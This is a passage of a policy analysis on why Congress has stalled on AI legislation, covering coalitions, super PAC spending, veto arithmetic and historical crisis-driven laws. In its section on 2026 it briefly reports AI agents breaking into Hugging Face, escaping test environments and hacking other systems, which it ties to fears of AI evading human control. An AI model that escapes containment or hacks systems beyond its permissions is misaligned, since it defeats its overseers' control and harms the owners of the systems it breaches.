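This opposition explains much of what happened in 2025 and 2026, but not the earlier failures. In 2022 Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the White House. The Biden administration supported the platform bill and called for a national privacy law, but Congress passed neither. In 2024 President Biden urged the House to pass KOSA, and it did not. Presidential support helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass, but that bill had almost no opponents in Congress.

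Trump may become a more direct obstacle in January, when Democrats take control of the congressional schedule. A president rarely needs to veto a bill that his own party's leaders won't bring to a vote. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill will have to survive a possible veto. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes there to end a filibuster but 11 to override a veto. Trump's position may change, however. Reuters reported that in early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

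### Leaving AI to the president and the states

Members of Congress can avoid a difficult vote if someone else acts first. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, during Schumer's forums. On 29 September 2026, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Johnson praised the industry's own statement of principles but did not commit to legislation. Later that day the White House published a commitment signed by Trump and the executives, Roll Call reported. Its statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" gave members a reason to wait.

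It is hard to tell whether executive action causes Congress to delay or results from the delay. William Howell argues in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents act alone more often when Congress is too divided to pass a law or overturn their actions. On that view, an executive order on AI is partly a result of gridlock.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also counts against this explanation, because Congress passed it even though nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images without consent. Members seem willing to act on a subject the states already cover if the federal law is popular and leaves state protections in place.

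### Uncertainty about what to require

Some members may not know what an AI law should require. The harm and the remedy in the TAKE IT DOWN Act could be described in a sentence, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September 2026 a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, but conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about what those should be.

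The privacy bills suggest that a better understanding of AI would not be enough for Congress to pass a comprehensive statute. Congress had debated consumer privacy for more than two decades, and the 2022 bill was detailed enough for 53 committee members to support it. The remaining disputes were over who would lose power or money, and more research would not have settled them.

Congress can also deal with uncertainty by setting a goal and letting an agency work out the details, but this will be harder in 2027. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that Congress gives agencies less freedom when different parties control Congress and the White House. Democrats may hesitate to give broad powers over AI to a Commerce Secretary whom Trump chose. In addition, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear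 statute. A vague AI law would therefore leave more to the courts, which gives members more reason to write the technical details themselves, even though they know less about those than about any other part of the law.

### Was Congress right to wait?

Opponents of a comprehensive statute argue that existing law already applies to AI. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot commits it, employers can't escape discrimination law by using software, and injured people can sue for negligence. Trump has made a version of this argument, claiming that the government already has enough power over AI companies.

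They also argue that an early statute would have become outdated. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to get a license, and anyone can now download better models. Similarly, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT came out in 2022.

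Congress is slow to fix old technology laws, which makes mistakes more harmful. A 1986 law lets investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because people then rarely left messages on a provider's server for that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate.

Supporters of legislation reply that existing law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. That law generally doesn't require a developer to test a model before using it, or to tell the federal government when the developer loses control of one. Schiff argues that "unenforceable voluntary commitments" won't be enough for AI. Senator Brian Schatz asked on the Senate floor in September whether companies preparing for record stock offerings would choose safety over shareholder profit.

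Legislators can also help keep a statute current by letting a regulator update the thresholds, as some bills would, or by setting an expiry date so that Congress has to reconsider the law. A duty to report serious incidents is less likely to become outdated than a license tied to a particular generation of models, because it doesn't depend on how the models work. If Congress had imposed that duty in 2023, it would now have three years of reports to help it decide what else to require.

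The case for waiting was therefore strong for detailed licensing rules in 2023 but much weaker for incident reporting. Congress's difficulty in updating laws supports both sides, because a gap in the law can last as long as a bad rule. Some advocates of light regulation now want Congress to act. Londono sees a Democratic Congress and a president who can veto its bills as an opportunity for a modest law that addresses the main concerns about AI.

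## Which alliances and events could carry an AI bill through Congress?

Democrats and a few Republicans who distrust large technology companies could probably get an AI safety bill through Congress in 2027, but President Trump could veto it. The incidents and warnings of 2026 made AI a prominent political issue but did not unite its critics behind one bill. In past crises, Congress acted fastest when the harm was obvious and a bill was already written.

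### Who wants what

| Group | What it mainly wants | What divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Populists, such as Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders | Less power for AI companies | Whether to test models or halt development |
| Technical centrists, such as Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu and Beyer | Rules for the most capable models | State laws, and who does the testing |
| Light-touch Republicans, such as Cruz and Johnson | Few new duties for developers | Whether Congress needs to act at all |
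| Democrats focused on civil rights and labor, such as Markey and Clarke | Protection from biased software and job losses | How much priority to give catastrophic risks |
| Safety groups | Independent testing before release | How much to concede to get a bill passed |
| Child-safety groups | Duties for chatbot and social media companies | Age checks |
| Unions | A say in how employers use AI | Data centers, which construction workers build |
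| State attorneys general | Freedom to enforce their own laws | How strict those laws should be |

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026, Roll Call reported. Both distrust the companies building AI, but the populist left and right would struggle to agree on who should control those companies. Sanders wants a Cabinet department for AI, while Hawley has warned since 2023 that companies capture their regulators. The two sides are more likely to agree on testing and liability, and Hawley already has Democratic partners for bills on both. He has also worked with Mark Warner on a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, a subject that matters to unions.

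Trahan spoke at the assembly too, although her first attempt at a deal had divided her party. Six days after she and Obernolte published their June draft, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described some Democrats as seeking compromise and others sweeping regulation. By September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Her November revision, which lets states keep stronger laws, should be easier for Democrats to support, but Obernolte has not joined her on it.

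Some writers on the left doubt the case for new safety legislation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Democrats were panicking when officials could use existing laws. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. This possible motive is a good reason to examine any rule that would restrain all the companies at once, since it could spare them the cost of competing. It is a weaker objection to audits and incident reports, which would add to their costs.

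State attorneys general are better placed to block a bill than to help pass one. Forty of them, from both parties, signed a letter against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025. Child-safety groups can do more to win votes, because parents who have lost a child are persuasive witnesses. A frontier bill might pass more easily as part of a child-safety package, but it would then depend on the House and Senate settling their dispute over a duty of care.

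### Companies and campaign money

AI companies' public positions don't always match their leaders' political spending. OpenAI backs the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Anthropic supports Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, but the bill Anthropic showed to Congress would also override some state laws.

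Both networks include super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million between August and December 2025 and had $39.3 million left. The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of that year, according to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site. The larger figure includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The public can't fully check it because such nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors.

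The main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, and $75 million of it came from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

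AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported. Some of the most revealing results were these:

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
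| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Republican Laurie Buckhout's primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 on Republican Rhett Marques's primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
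| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |

The House figures for November come from White (2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* gives a lower figure for the spending for Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost to Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore paid to replace one supporter of regulation with another, which made Bores's defeat a weaker warning to other legislators against regulating AI. The two networks put about two-fifths of their primary spending into that contest. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

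The networks were copying a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, which was to build a large fund and punish a few opponents to frighten the rest. In 2024 the industry claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 it spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won anyway, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Members of Congress may now fear this kind of spending less. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and its donors can easily give more.

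The results were less clearly a defeat for the industry's campaign against regulation than Public First claimed when it called them a "crushing blow." Democrats did well nationally, and most Republicans backed by either network lost, including Marques, whom Public First had helped. Anger over data centers hurt some candidates, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that it helped shape key races. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can oppose a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without having a view on whether the government should test frontier models.

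### How a crisis can lead to a law

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), an influential study of how subjects get government attention. Kingdon found that three things usually develop separately: a problem that people want solved, a set of worked-out proposals, and a political mood that favors action. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, and someone who has been promoting a proposal can attach it to the problem. A window can open on a predictable date, as with an election, or without warning, as with a disaster. It may soon close because people lose interest, officials take a smaller step, or nobody has an acceptable proposal ready.

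Thomas Birkland's study of disasters, *After Disaster* (1997), defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Officials then can't keep the problem quiet, and groups that already wanted change have new evidence.

Oil spill legislation is a useful comparison for AI because it also involved a dispute over preemption. Congress had argued since the 1970s over a liability law for spills, partly because the House wanted to replace state laws and the Senate did not. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep stricter rules. The spill made continued deadlock harder to defend, though it did not settle which level of government should regulate.

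### Two disasters that led to laws

President Franklin Roosevelt's administration had sought a stronger drug law since 1933, against resistance from medicine makers and advertisers. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide caused a mass poisoning. The FDA could seize it only on the technical ground that an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. If the manufacturer had called it a solution, the agency would have had no power to act.

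Parents and doctors could see exactly what had gone wrong, and Congress had a bill it could amend. Congress added the safety requirement for new drugs, and Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. As a compromise, the act let a company sell its drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. Some people now suggest similar automatic deadlines for AI models.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act followed two corporate failures. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. The Republican House passed a modest bill in April 2002. On 18 June, a committee in the Democratic Senate approved a stronger bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland, but the Senate bill's prospects were uncertain as attention to Enron faded. A week after the committee vote, the telephone company WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill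 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush, who had favored milder rules, signed the final version on 30 July.

The act created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited. It also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. The WorldCom fraud mattered so much because it came to light when a detailed bill was waiting for a vote, and because a second fraud made it hard to call Enron an exception.

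### A scandal that did not

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress for two days, and members introduced several privacy bills, but none of them passed.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 was sudden and widely known, so a lack of publicity can't explain why Congress passed no privacy law in response. Few Facebook users could point to an injury, whereas the families of people poisoned by Elixir Sulfanilamide and the investors who lost money in WorldCom could. Congress also had no privacy bill close to passage. California enacted a strong privacy law that June, which turned the federal debate toward whether a national law should override state ones. Congress could also leave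 punishment to the FTC, which fined Facebook $5 billion the following year under its existing powers.

### What happened in 2026

So far AI's crisis looks more like Cambridge Analytica than the elixir. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) linked such attacks to fears that AI could evade human control. These attacks count as focusing events under Birkland's definition, but they mostly revealed the possibility of greater harm and left no large group of victims for members of Congress to answer to.

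The public warnings in September came from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). A warning can direct attention to a problem before anyone is hurt, but opponents can dismiss a forecast more easily than deaths like those the elixir caused. Trump called the danger a hoax.

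Members responded quickly. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Solender reported that within days Representatives Russell Fry (R-South Carolina) and Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia) were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and that the caucus would work on a federal framework. By early December members had also proposed a ban on superintelligence, liability for rogue agents and three frontier bills. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and plenty of proposals, but no bill that a majority was ready to pass.

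Solender said the parties cooperate most often during crises, citing laws on infrastructure, computer chips and guns that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022. The gun law fits this description best, because President Biden signed it a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, whereas members had wanted more infrastructure spending for years. Congress limited the gun law to measures that enough Republicans would accept, which suggests that a sudden AI disaster might produce a narrow law more easily than a comprehensive one.

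The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies may also have reduced the pressure on Congress, because members can say that somebody is dealing with the problem, as they could after the FTC's fine over Cambridge Analytica. If the companies miss their deadlines or another agent escapes despite the promised controls, the accord could instead become an argument for binding rules.

### The new majority and the veto

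On 1 December, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen 38 to 12 for the Democratic leadership in the Senate. It was the first contested election for the post in more than three decades, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen had complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" on AI and called for mandatory independent evaluations, Giella reported. But the contest was also about generational change and the party's economic message, so it was not a vote on AI policy. Ed Markey and Peter Welch, both sponsors of AI bills, backed Van Hollen, according to Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026).

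Schumer's office has promised comprehensive AI legislation. From January he will have much more control over the Senate's schedule, and the senators who voted for Van Hollen can hold him to that promise. Several Republican senators support AI safety measures, such as Hawley's testing program and Kennedy's shutdown requirement. A bill that stays close to those ideas could plausibly win the four or more Republican votes Democrats need to end a filibuster. Winning the 11 needed to override a veto would be much harder.

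Near-unanimous support in Congress could also get an AI bill past a veto. In 2002, such support led Bush to sign a stronger law than he had wanted. A similar vote on AI is hard to imagine without a disaster or a change of position by Trump, whose support would make it much easier for other Republicans to vote yes.

Democrats also have to decide how much they want a law that Trump would sign. Sen. Hickenlooper's office published a letter that called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election and listed AI safety as one of three priorities. A modest law would show that the party can govern, while a vetoed bill would give it a 2028 campaign issue but leave developers with no new federal duties.

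### Are laws made in a crisis bad laws?

Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had passed old proposals in a panic without asking whether they worked. Most studies had found, for example, that barring auditors from selling other services did not improve audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated that a rule on internal controls would cost each company about $91,000 a year, but a 2005 survey of mostly large companies by Financial Executives International found an average first-year cost of more than $4 million.

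John Coffee of Columbia University replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that waiting for calm usually means getting no reform, because companies lobby all the time while ordinary investors organize only after they have lost money. Once public attention fades, companies can weaken the law or persuade regulators not to enforce it. Romano's preferred remedy was an expiry date that forces Congress to reconsider the law, but Coffee thought this would give lobbyists another chance to remove it after the public had stopped paying attention.

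Romano's warning applies most strongly to untested AI rules, such as limits on how fast a model's capabilities may grow. A crisis would leave little time to work out how to measure that growth. Coffee's argument is stronger for incident reports and outside audits, which three states have written into law and members of Congress have discussed since 2023. An expiry date also seems less risky for these measures than Coffee's argument implies, if the reports are public and Congress has several years of evidence before it votes again.

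Congress can reduce the danger of a rushed law by holding hearings and a markup before the next incident. Sarbanes's committee had held ten hearings before it approved his bill, so senators had a worked-out text when WorldCom's fraud became public. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act's draft text were days old in early December 2026. If a disaster came in January, members would have to choose between bills that no committee had examined.
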